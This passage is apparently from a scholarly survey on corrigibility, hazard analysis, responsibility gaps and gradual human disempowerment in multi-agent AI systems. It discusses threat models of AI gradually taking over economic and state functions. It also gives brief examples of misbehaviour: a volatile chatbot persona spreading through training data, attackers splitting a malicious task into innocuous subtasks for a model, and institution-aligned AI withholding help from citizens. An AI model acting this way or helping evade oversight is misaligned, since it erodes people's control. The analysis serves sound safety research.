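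Aviation provides a more complete model. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators grounded every aircraft of that type in March 2019, whichever airline owned it. They acted on different days, with China moving on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The US order let planes already in the air finish their flights, and each plane could return to service only after specified corrections. Grounding the whole fleet made sense because all the planes shared a design flaw that engineers could correct, whereas the AI systems in the ten-firm example have no such flaw.

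Perez proposes reforms in two layers. The first would ensure that people can stop a dangerous system. It would include a duty to maintain a stopping mechanism at each point where an AI agent can be halted, emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. The second would prepare for failed stops with backup channels and measures to contain and repair the damage.

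The emergency power over infrastructure comes closest to a way of stopping a whole market. If the ten firms all rented servers from the same three companies, an order to those companies would reach every firm, as well as any newcomer that used them. But hospitals and banks might use the same servers, so a broad order could do great damage. Most of the other measures concern one dangerous system at a time. Each of the ten firms could have a perfect way to stop its own AI and still drop its check-ins.

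### Correcting a system of many parts

For a market or another system of many parts, corrigibility would have to mean that a recognised authority can change a harmful activity, whichever participants carry it out, without cutting people off from what they need. Soares and colleagues' conditions would become:

| A single AI system | A system of many parts |
|---|---|
| Tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off | The activity decreases on the authority's order and does not return through other participants |
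| Does not manipulate or deceive its programmers | Participants give the authority accurate information about what they do and its effects |
| Repairs or reports broken safety measures | Somebody has a duty to keep the means of correction working |
| Creates only corrigible agents | New firms and AI systems come under the same rules |

A market can be correctable without being an agent or having any attitude towards correction. Whether it can be corrected depends on its participants and the laws and infrastructure that connect them. Corrigible AI systems would make correction easier, because orders would meet less resistance, but they would not be enough and might not always be necessary. Perez notes that an AI model acts through ordinary software, so people can sometimes stop it by closing an account or revoking a password, whatever the model produces.

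Regulators could also use the definition to measure how corrigible a market is. If a regulator stops a firm that handles 10% of the business done without check-ins, and its rivals' unchecked business then grows by 9% of the original total, the order has reduced unchecked business by only 1%. An order requiring every firm, including newcomers, to check a tenth of its unchecked business might reduce the total by nearly 10%. Regulators could try such orders on a small scale before an emergency and see how much of the activity returned.

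The authority would also have to use its power well. In the off-switch game, deferring to someone who often makes mistakes can be worse than acting alone, and a mistaken order to a whole market would affect everyone in it. Independent courts can help correct such mistakes, but they may delay an urgent stop. In 2010 a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling, imposed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect.

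## System hazards and responsibility spread over many parties

An authority that can correct a market still has to know what to watch for before harm occurs. Safety engineers for aircraft and chemical plants have the same problem, and many take a sociotechnical view, in which safety is a property of a technology together with the people who use it, the organisations that run it and the rules they follow. We can therefore ask whether a court system or a market is safe without first deciding whether it is an agent.

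*STPA Handbook*, by the safety engineers Leveson and Thomas (2018), describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. Pilots were braking too hard because the simulator did not reproduce the slight dip they feel when a real plane stops. The best remedy was to improve the software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

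### Accidents in which no part fails

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Nancy Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of cooling water and of a catalyst, which speeds up the reaction. The computer was programmed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day it detected low oil in a gearbox when the reactor had just received catalyst and the cooling water had only begun to increase. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

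Every part of the reactor worked as its designers had specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. Leveson argues that accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces constraints on how the parts of a system behave together. In the reactor, the cooling had to keep up with the catalyst, and nothing ensured that it did. Safety therefore differs from reliability. Engineers can test whether a valve opens when it should, but its safety depends on the plant around it. The AI teams that lost their client's limit on misinformation had a similar flaw, because no agent was responsible for enforcing it.

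Constraints can also weaken gradually. In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, became the worst industrial accident in history. In the years before, managers under pressure to cut costs had removed refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. No single decision made the plant dangerous. A maintenance mistake set off the leak, but Leveson argues that something else would have if that mistake hadn't. The ten firms that drop their check-ins weaken a safeguard in the same way, each for a reason that makes sense from its own position.

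The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents like the one at the reactor "system accidents". In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that they are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In a system with complex interaction, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. The reactor had both properties, since a gearbox could affect the cooling and the reaction left little time to respond. Automated share trading is also tightly coupled, but the flooded court is not, because its queue takes months to grow.

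Safety devices can make a system less safe by adding interactions. NASA tested an experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software, in case one failed. Leveson reports that the control software worked perfectly, and that every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions. Adding AI monitors to a team of AI agents carries a similar risk.

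Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power. Leveson thinks designers can prevent system accidents by finding and controlling the unsafe interactions. Accidents alone can't settle this disagreement, because anyone can describe an accident afterwards as a failure to enforce some constraint. To settle it, we need to know whether engineers can find the constraint beforehand. Leveson and Thomas report that their method found every cause that older methods found, and many more. In some comparisons, only their method found the cause of a real accident that the analysts didn't know had happened. They developed the method themselves, though, and nearly all their examples come from engineering.

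### A hazard analysis of the flooded court

Suppose a justice ministry applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a chatbot that drafts appeals against refused welfare benefits. The ministry begins with the losses it wants to prevent, which can be anything the people affected find unacceptable. Here, the loss is people going without money they are entitled to.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. If the court decides 50 claims a day, the ministry might define the hazard as a queue of more than 3,000 claims, which means a wait of more than 60 working days. The definition leaves out the chatbot and the clerks because naming a culprit at this stage would make it easy to overlook other causes. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the queue must not exceed 3,000 claims.

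The next step is to work out who could enforce the constraint, and what feedback they get:

| Who | What they can do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Hire judges, change the filing rules | Yearly court statistics |
| Court clerks | Group similar claims together | The length of the queue each day |
| Benefits office | Correct bad refusals before anyone appeals | The court's rulings |
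| Chatbot company | Make drafts shorter, warn users whose case is weak | Users' ratings |

The clerks see the problem first but can't hire anyone, while the company, which could shorten the drafts, learns nothing about the queue. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing such a structure can reveal mismatches like these.

The ministry then asks how each action could contribute to the hazard. Thomas (2020) lists four ways: someone fails to take an action, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long. For example, the ministry might never hire temporary judges, move them from another court whose queue then grows too long, hire them too late, or dismiss them before they have cleared the backlog.

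Finally, the ministry looks for reasons why these things might happen. Suppose the queue is 500 claims when chatbots raise new claims from 50 to 75 a day. The queue then grows by 25 a day and reaches 3,000 after 100 working days. If the yearly statistics arrive after 250 working days, the queue will already be 6,750 and the wait 135 days. If new judges need 60 working days to start, the ministry must decide to hire them by day 40, when the queue is 1,500. So the clerks should report the queue to the ministry every week, and the ministry should act when the queue reaches 1,500.

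We can reach this conclusion without establishing whether the chatbot is aligned, but someone still has to choose which losses to count. If the ministry counted only delay, a filing fee would look like a good remedy, even if it stopped poor people from appealing.

The method also assumes that somebody has enough authority to act on the results. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw a system's boundary around the parts its designers can at least partly control. In the ten-firm example, an analyst could easily write the constraint that firms must keep their check-ins, but the table would have no row for anyone able to enforce it, so the analysis could only reveal that an enforcer was missing.

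### Whether safety is a property of the model

AI researchers have adopted parts of this view. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three layers: capability (what a system produces in tests), human interaction (what happens when people use it) and systemic impact (its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment). The appeals chatbot might do well at the first two layers, by citing the right laws and giving claimants drafts they understand, while the court's queue doubled.

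The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They are mainly concerned with misuse. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to a malicious website. The model that writes the message has no information about the website, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

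The espionage campaign in which hackers gave copies of Claude harmless-looking subtasks supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But the argument is weaker when one AI agent does the whole job, because an agent that builds the malicious website, writes the email and sends it has the context that the model in their example lacks. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it.

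In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) objects to blanket statements that safety is, or is not, a property of the model. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system, and deciding which takes skill.

One way to assign responsibility is to compare what each party would have to spend to prevent the harm. Suppose the chatbot sometimes invents court rulings. If its developer can correct this for €2 million, while 1,000 courts would each have to spend €20,000 a year on checking citations, the developer's remedy costs a tenth as much in the first year alone. But to shorten the queue, the model would have to refuse to draft appeals, which would turn away people with good cases as well as bad ones. Hiring judges may cost more money but does less harm. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to the "least cost avoider" principle, by which the law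 places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply.

### Many hands

The party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply is not necessarily the one morally responsible for it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the results. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, compare this with Pettit's "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members are.

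A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody is responsible, or responsible enough, although it seems that somebody should be. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards at every level, yet nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm.

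List would close this gap by holding the company itself responsible. A group can bear responsibility if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. List suggests requiring powerful organisations to show that they meet these conditions before they are licensed to operate. This could work for an AI developer or a hospital, but not for harm caused by an unorganised crowd. List accepts that some such harms leave nobody to hold responsible. A freak stampede among pedestrians who have done nothing wrong, for example, resembles a natural disaster.

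### What it costs to avoid gaps

*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) proves that a group can rule out gaps in responsibility only by accepting a drawback. On this account, a person is responsible for a feature of an outcome if they are capable of moral choice, their action helped cause that feature, and they could have acted in a way that was less likely to help cause it.

They imagine a hiring committee whose votes are tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice study voting theory, and Charlie studies statistics. The chair, who voted for Ben, breaks the tie in his favour. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a voting theorist, because that vote contributed to the tie and a vote for Charlie would have made this result less likely. But that member is not responsible for the department hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie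 is partly responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a voting theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the decision.

Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. They define a dictator as someone who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do, and prove that any procedure without one will leave a responsibility gap or fragment responsibility in at least some circumstances.

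They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or a dictator. Gaps could let culpable managers escape responsibility for corporate disasters, while a dictator concentrates power. But with fragmentation, people can argue endlessly about which features matter most, and members with equal influence may end up with unequal responsibility.

The theorem treats almost any feature of an outcome as morally relevant, even trivial ones, though the proof does not need them all. The circumstances that produce the gap or fragmentation may also be very unlikely. The theorem covers only individuals, so responsible groups of the kind List describes might fill some of the gaps.

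Whether the ten firms leave a responsibility gap depends on what responsibility requires. Suppose the market crashes if at least three firms drop their check-ins, and all ten do. If we treat each firm as an individual, all ten are responsible on Braham and van Hees's account. Any three firms' choices were enough to cause the crash, and each firm could have avoided contributing by keeping its check-ins. But the alternative must be reasonable, so a firm might object that keeping its check-ins would have bankrupted it.

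*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a party is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did. No firm could have guaranteed that, so under this test nobody is responsible for the crash. By Google DeepMind's definition of structural harm, every such harm leaves a responsibility gap on this test, because if a party could have guaranteed prevention, it could have prevented the harm by changing its own behaviour, and the harm would not have been structural.

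Jiang and Naumov propose asking who is responsible for the gap. Suppose two factories each hold enough pollutant to kill all the fish in a river. Factory A decides first, and factory B sees what it does. If A holds back and B pollutes, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A pollutes, neither factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival, so there is a gap. But by holding back, A could have ensured that somebody would be responsible if the fish died. A therefore has second-order responsibility, that is, responsibility for the gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each party acts once, in a known order, and sees the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at some level.

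They give the example of a conference reviewer who fails to review a paper. The reviewer is responsible, but if nobody assigned a reviewer, the person in charge of the conference is. Likewise, if no official had the task of watching the court's queue, the ministry is responsible. Regulators can therefore reduce responsibility gaps by settling who decides last and what that person must know when deciding. But having parties decide in order does not always prevent a gap. In Jiang and Naumov (2025), *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and a governor agree. If the first to decide refuses, there is a gap. The first could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life by agreeing, because the second might still have refused, and the second cannot overrule the first's refusal.

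### Too many responsible parties

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harms from AI usually have too many responsible parties rather than too few. He understands responsibility as answerability: others can properly ask a person to explain and justify what they did. On his account, people are answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. For example, a careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the parents an answer, and would be callous to walk away.

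Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol's software speeds up when it detects a clear road, and sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for one. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both Carol and Dan have to answer for it. The testers, the interface designers and the officials who checked that the car met safety standards may have to answer for it too. Adding more people does not reduce each person's responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them.

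When many parties are responsible for a harm, holding all of them to account is impractical, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can ease this dilemma by volunteering to answer for the harm, since it is not unjust to question someone who has offered.

Critics can reply that by a responsibility gap people mean that nobody is to blame, and that a faultless driver's explanation does not change that. Kiener answers that if people reliably explained themselves, there might be little further need for blame, except where their explanations revealed a fault. The two sides may agree about the facts of a case, since a dozen people may have to answer for a crash even if none of them is to blame.

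Many parties can be responsible for a harm without everyone involved being responsible. Claimants who use a chatbot to appeal add to the court's queue, but they have a right to appeal and no obvious duty to keep the queue short. The ministry does have that duty. It is less clear whether the chatbot company does, though lawmakers could settle the matter by imposing one.

### What developers, deployers and regulators should do

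The two views call for different measures:

| Party | If some harms have no responsible party | If many parties are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Accept specific duties before releasing a model | Keep records that explain their design choices |
| Deployers | Appoint someone with the information and authority to intervene | Explain how they set up and supervised the system, even if they did nothing wrong |
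| Regulators | Refuse a licence if nobody has a necessary duty | Decide whom victims should approach first, and collect the answers in one inquiry |

These measures are compatible, and a hazard analysis would help with both, since it lists what each party knows and can do. But licensing may be a heavy burden for small deployers, and records are of little use if companies can keep them secret. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. They also argue that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, should bear some of the costs of the harmful ones, though in 2024 they saw no legal way to enforce this.

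One such means would be strict liability, which makes a party pay for a harm even if it was not at fault. List has proposed allowing autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the AI can act as a moral agent or someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that this may place the cost of a beneficial technology on people who are not morally responsible for its harms. For medical AI, it suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without anyone having to prove who was at fault.

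Insurance can pay victims even when responsibility is split among many parties, but it may do little to prevent harm. If each of the ten firms paid the same premium whatever it did, each would still gain €8 million by dropping its check-ins. To deter this, the insurer would have to charge firms without check-ins over €8 million more, and it would need a way to identify them.

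## Whether a society can be called misaligned

Taxes, regulation and insurance can correct the behaviour of firms only while the institutions behind these measures still serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken those institutions even if no AI system disobeyed its users. The paper describes this as a loss of alignment, applying the word to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI systems.

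The paper defines alignment as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want (individually or collectively)". For a large system such as an economy or a state, this is societal alignment. The paper doesn't claim that present societies satisfy people fully, and it leaves open whether those societies are just.

Intent alignment depends on what a system is trying to do, so an AI can be intent aligned and still buy the wrong fruit. Societal alignment depends on results, so it can apply to an economy, which isn't trying to do anything. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a system keeps rewarding outcomes people want. Taken literally, though, the definition also makes an economy less aligned after a bad harvest, even if everyone's incentives are unchanged.

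### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of control will weaken.
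4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all become increasingly misaligned, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit control is easy to overlook. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee mostly to earn a living, and their customers can pay for it because they earn a living too. Nobody has to care about coffee drinkers in general. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach people by default, and their purchases would have less effect on what firms produce. The change could start before AI can do the work, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

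States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that relies on human police has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so can give less attention to its citizens.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology circulating without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild early case from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and both kinds of text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

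Losing implicit control weakens explicit control because votes and protests have more force when people can also withhold something the government needs. Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year, €80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. A general strike that halves the revenue from those taxes costs the government €40 billion. If AI companies later pay €90 billion of the total and workers pay €10 billion, the same strike costs €5 billion. People can still vote, but a government that ignored the result would have much less to lose.

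The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would come to depend on the government for their income just as it stopped depending on their taxes.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim, and the evidence for that claim is indirect. Pensioners are politically powerful in many democracies even though they do no paid work, but they live among working people who expect to retire, so their power is weak evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works. Norway is still a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive some loss of dependence, but they don't show that institutions could survive losing nearly all of it.

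A society's dependence on people has never been enough by itself to make it serve them. Slave economies relied on human labour but did not serve the people who supplied it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have committed genocide while depending on people. In their view, dependence at least set a limit, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

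### Richer people with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be wealthier than today but influence a shrinking part of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. The numbers below are invented, and measure the economy by how many necessities its output could buy:

| | Whole economy | Part that people direct | Their share |
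|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Relative disempowerment | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Absolute disempowerment | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

Under relative disempowerment, people can buy more than five times as much as they can today. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by how well a system gives people what they want, so by their definition the economy may be better aligned than it is now. Yet they count this outcome as an enormous loss because humanity can no longer direct most resources towards its own ends. Their argument is therefore largely about people's influence rather than the satisfaction their definition measures.

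One way to reconcile the two is to say that people want influence for its own sake. Many do, though some might trade it for five times the income. The other way is to predict that a society people cannot influence will eventually stop satisfying them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest how this could happen. AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, for example by paying more for a field than any farmer could earn from it. Food could become unaffordable even while entertainment was almost free.

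But this doesn't follow from relative disempowerment alone. People with a stable 5% of a vast economy could buy plenty of food, provided the state protected their property. The danger is that their share keeps falling, or that the state stops protecting their property because it no longer needs them.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a gradual catastrophe. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, the familiar scenario in which a very powerful AI causes one abrupt disaster.

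If a society can withstand a shock of size 10, and six disruptions each lower this limit by 1, then a shock of size 5, which it would once have survived, will destroy it. The chemical plant at Bhopal, weakened by years of cuts, failed in a similar way.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, in which several problems make one another harder to manage. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and democracies have adopted surveillance once associated with authoritarian states. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

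People can see things going wrong in the accumulative risk scenario. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the economy may grow, crime may fall and public services may improve while people lose influence, and no triggering event is necessary. The two risks therefore have different warning signs. Someone worried about accumulative risk would check whether hospitals could work through a power cut, while for gradual disempowerment they would check who decides what the hospitals do.

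A society can also be fragile without being misaligned. It might give people nearly everything they want and still be one failure away from collapse. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis can explain how such a society ends without implying that it was ever misaligned.

### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might slow or reverse the trend, above all resistance from people who notice what is happening. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win protection from AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time, because many of the workers at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

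People also respond to what they expect, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of AI could produce mass movements and strict laws long before AI could replace most workers. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough. The change may then delay or prevent the breakthrough.

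Countries are likely to differ as well. Jedlička expects the European Union's tradition of social protection to soften the loss of jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tighter control over how companies use AI. Disempowerment might then advance in some places and stall in others, instead of being global and permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues consider some of this. They expect police equipped with AI to predict and stop unrest before it threatens a government. They also warn that countries that hold back might lose out economically, so that the most powerful states would be those where ordinary people have the least power. But they offer these effects as possibilities and do not show that the effects would outweigh the resistance Jedlička describes.

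Historical revolts aren't conclusive evidence either. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. The Hollywood writers' strike put pressure on the studios because they still needed writers. In the government tax example, a strike that would once have cost €40 billion later costs €5 billion, so resistance has the best chance while AI still does little of the work.

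People may have less reason to resist at that stage. Those who are getting richer may not mind losing influence, and by the time they can't afford food, a strike may achieve nothing. Jedlička's point about expectations is therefore the most important part of the critique, because people who act on what they fear will happen may do so while they still have leverage. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could also unfold for years before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

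### Whether aligned AI systems would warn people

Other critics doubt that people could lose control if they had AI systems that served them well. Before shareholders let AI run their company, they could ask their AI advisers whether the shareholders would still be in control in ten years. If the answer was no, the shareholders would choose another arrangement. They wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone, because each has a selfish reason to keep power. On this view, a few people or some misaligned AI systems might seize power, but humanity as a whole wouldn't lose it by accident.

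Some of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team have replied that most AI systems will serve institutions rather than individuals. Prime ministers and chief executives already spend much of their time doing what their office requires, and an AI aligned with a ministry might put the ministry ahead of the minister or the public. It might also tell citizens that their government needs radical reform, but refuse to help them because its rules forbid destabilising the state.

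In their other main reply, two teams of people and AI systems compete. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing, on condition that people remain in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, people will lose control even though both AIs did what they were asked. Critics respond that both teams might survive, with the second growing a little more slowly. Which outcome is more likely depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep people in charge, which Critch and Christiano also disputed.

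A warning helps most when its recipient can act on it without others' help. Shareholders can vote against a plan that would take away their control. A translator whose work AI can do more cheaply may receive an equally honest warning, but it won't restore demand for their work. So even if the critics are right about shareholders, many other people could lose their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues' definition refers to what humans want without specifying which humans, so it doesn't settle whether a society that served only its shareholders would be misaligned. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity has no consistent set of aims, and cites wars and colonialism as evidence that people regularly advance one group's interests at the expense of others. This makes it hard to say exactly how aligned a society is, but it matters less in extreme cases, since nearly everyone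 would agree that a society in which most people starve is failing them.

### Measuring alignment before the outcome is known

If disempowerment might become irreversible, people need to detect it early. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of a country's income goes to AI systems, how many major business decisions AI makes, what share of popular culture people create, and how complicated laws are. They acknowledge that many of these social systems have no outside standard of alignment. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people exert influence from AI that replaces them. For example, a minister who uses AI to read 10,000 letters from voters may become more responsive to the public, even though AI's role in government has grown.

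Asking people whether they are satisfied isn't enough. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, some users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

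Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

The study measures risks to individuals, mostly without knowing what users did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues distinguish these risks from the loss of influence over whole societies. Two of them, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two papers are not fully independent. Still, the ratings show why satisfaction is a poor warning sign. The problem could be worse at the scale of a society because culture shapes what people want. If AI systems produced most of a country's culture, they might bring people's wishes into line with what the country already provided. Measured alignment would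 then rise without any improvement in what the country provided.

A better measure might be how much outcomes change when people's wishes change. Suppose voters come to want €10 billion more spent on hospitals, and the government raises spending by €6 billion. If a similar change of opinion ten years later raises spending by only €2 billion, the state has become less responsive, even if its hospitals are excellent. Researchers could detect this decline long before the state did anything its citizens hated.

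Researchers would have to check that the government had not itself caused the change of opinion. They could study changes caused by outside events, such as the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, which turned more Germans against nuclear power. Within months, Germany's government decided to close all the country's reactors. This test is still imperfect, because the accident also gave the government new information about the risks.

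Responsiveness isn't always good, either. Courts protect minorities partly by denying majorities what they want. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve people better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. A sustained fall in responsiveness across many areas would be more worrying than a low level in one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends tracking such trends in military AI, where people might not notice a gradual loss of control until they had already given up their authority.

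### What the fall in workers' share of income shows

Workers' share of income is the most widely reported figure that might be relevant to disempowerment. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

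This is ten percentage points below the 60% of gross domestic product that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, has gone to labour for over a century. Gross domestic income and gross domestic product are equal in theory, but part of the gap arises because the two figures define labour income differently. Employee compensation leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, which broader measures of labour income partly include.

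The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using another measure. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that this share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. So the decline is real, but it began long before current AI systems existed. AI may have added to it recently, but these figures can't show by how much.

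Workers' pay can rise even as their share of the economy falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 130 and pay rises from 60 to 65, workers earn about 8% more while their share falls from 60% to 50%. International Business Times makes the same point about the United States, where profits have grown considerably faster than pay.

A smaller share also does not by itself show that workers have lost influence. Some workers own stock, directly or through pension funds, and so receive part of the profits. Workers who are hard to replace may also have great bargaining power while earning a small part of total income. Showing disempowerment would require evidence that strikes, votes or boycotts had less effect than before. The fall in labour's share is a reason to look for such evidence, because Kulveit and colleagues would expect such a fall early on, but it could have other causes.

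### Alignment without a designer or a goal

The word "alignment" can still describe how closely a system's behavior matches what people want, even if the system has no goals. A mechanic can measure how far a car's wheels are out of alignment, and an economy can similarly fit people's wishes more or less closely than it used to. Using the word this way also draws attention to whatever maintains the fit, such as a government's need for taxpayers.

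Society has no equivalent of the manufacturer's specification that a mechanic can look up. Nobody designed society as a whole, its members disagree about what it should do, and they learned many of their wishes from the culture they would be judging.

The word "misaligned" also doesn't explain a society's harms. An AI system's motives can help explain the harm it does, but an economy has no motives. Calling an economy misaligned because people are hungry only repeats that it isn't giving them what they need. The explanation has to come from particular incentives, such as a landowner's reason to sell farmland for a data centre.

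Christiano distinguishes misalignment from lack of ability in a single AI system, but the definition of societal alignment does not make this distinction. Patients may go without a medicine because nobody knows how to make it or because nobody would profit from making it. Society fails to satisfy the patients in both cases, but different incentives would help only in the second.

A society also can't be retrained the way a model can. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to avoid a limit the more profit it costs them. For the longer term, they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a civilisation made up of people and AI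 systems. They say nobody yet has a compelling picture of such a civilisation.

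## What an alignment target could be for many interacting systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for "ecosystem alignment" but leaves open what people and AI systems should be aligned with. The alignment target for a single assistant could be its user's instructions, but nobody can give instructions to an economy, which affects millions of people who want different things.

Choosing a social welfare function doesn't settle the matter, because people disagree about which one to use. Researchers have proposed other targets: a fair procedure, rules for how AI systems interact, lasting cooperation, richer accounts of what people value, and people's power to notice and correct bad outcomes. Four questions help to judge them:

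- **Disagreement:** does the target give an answer when people want different things?
- **Measurement:** can anyone tell how far a system is from the target?
- **Action:** can anyone bring the system closer to it?
- **Pressure:** does the target still work once capable systems try to score well on it?

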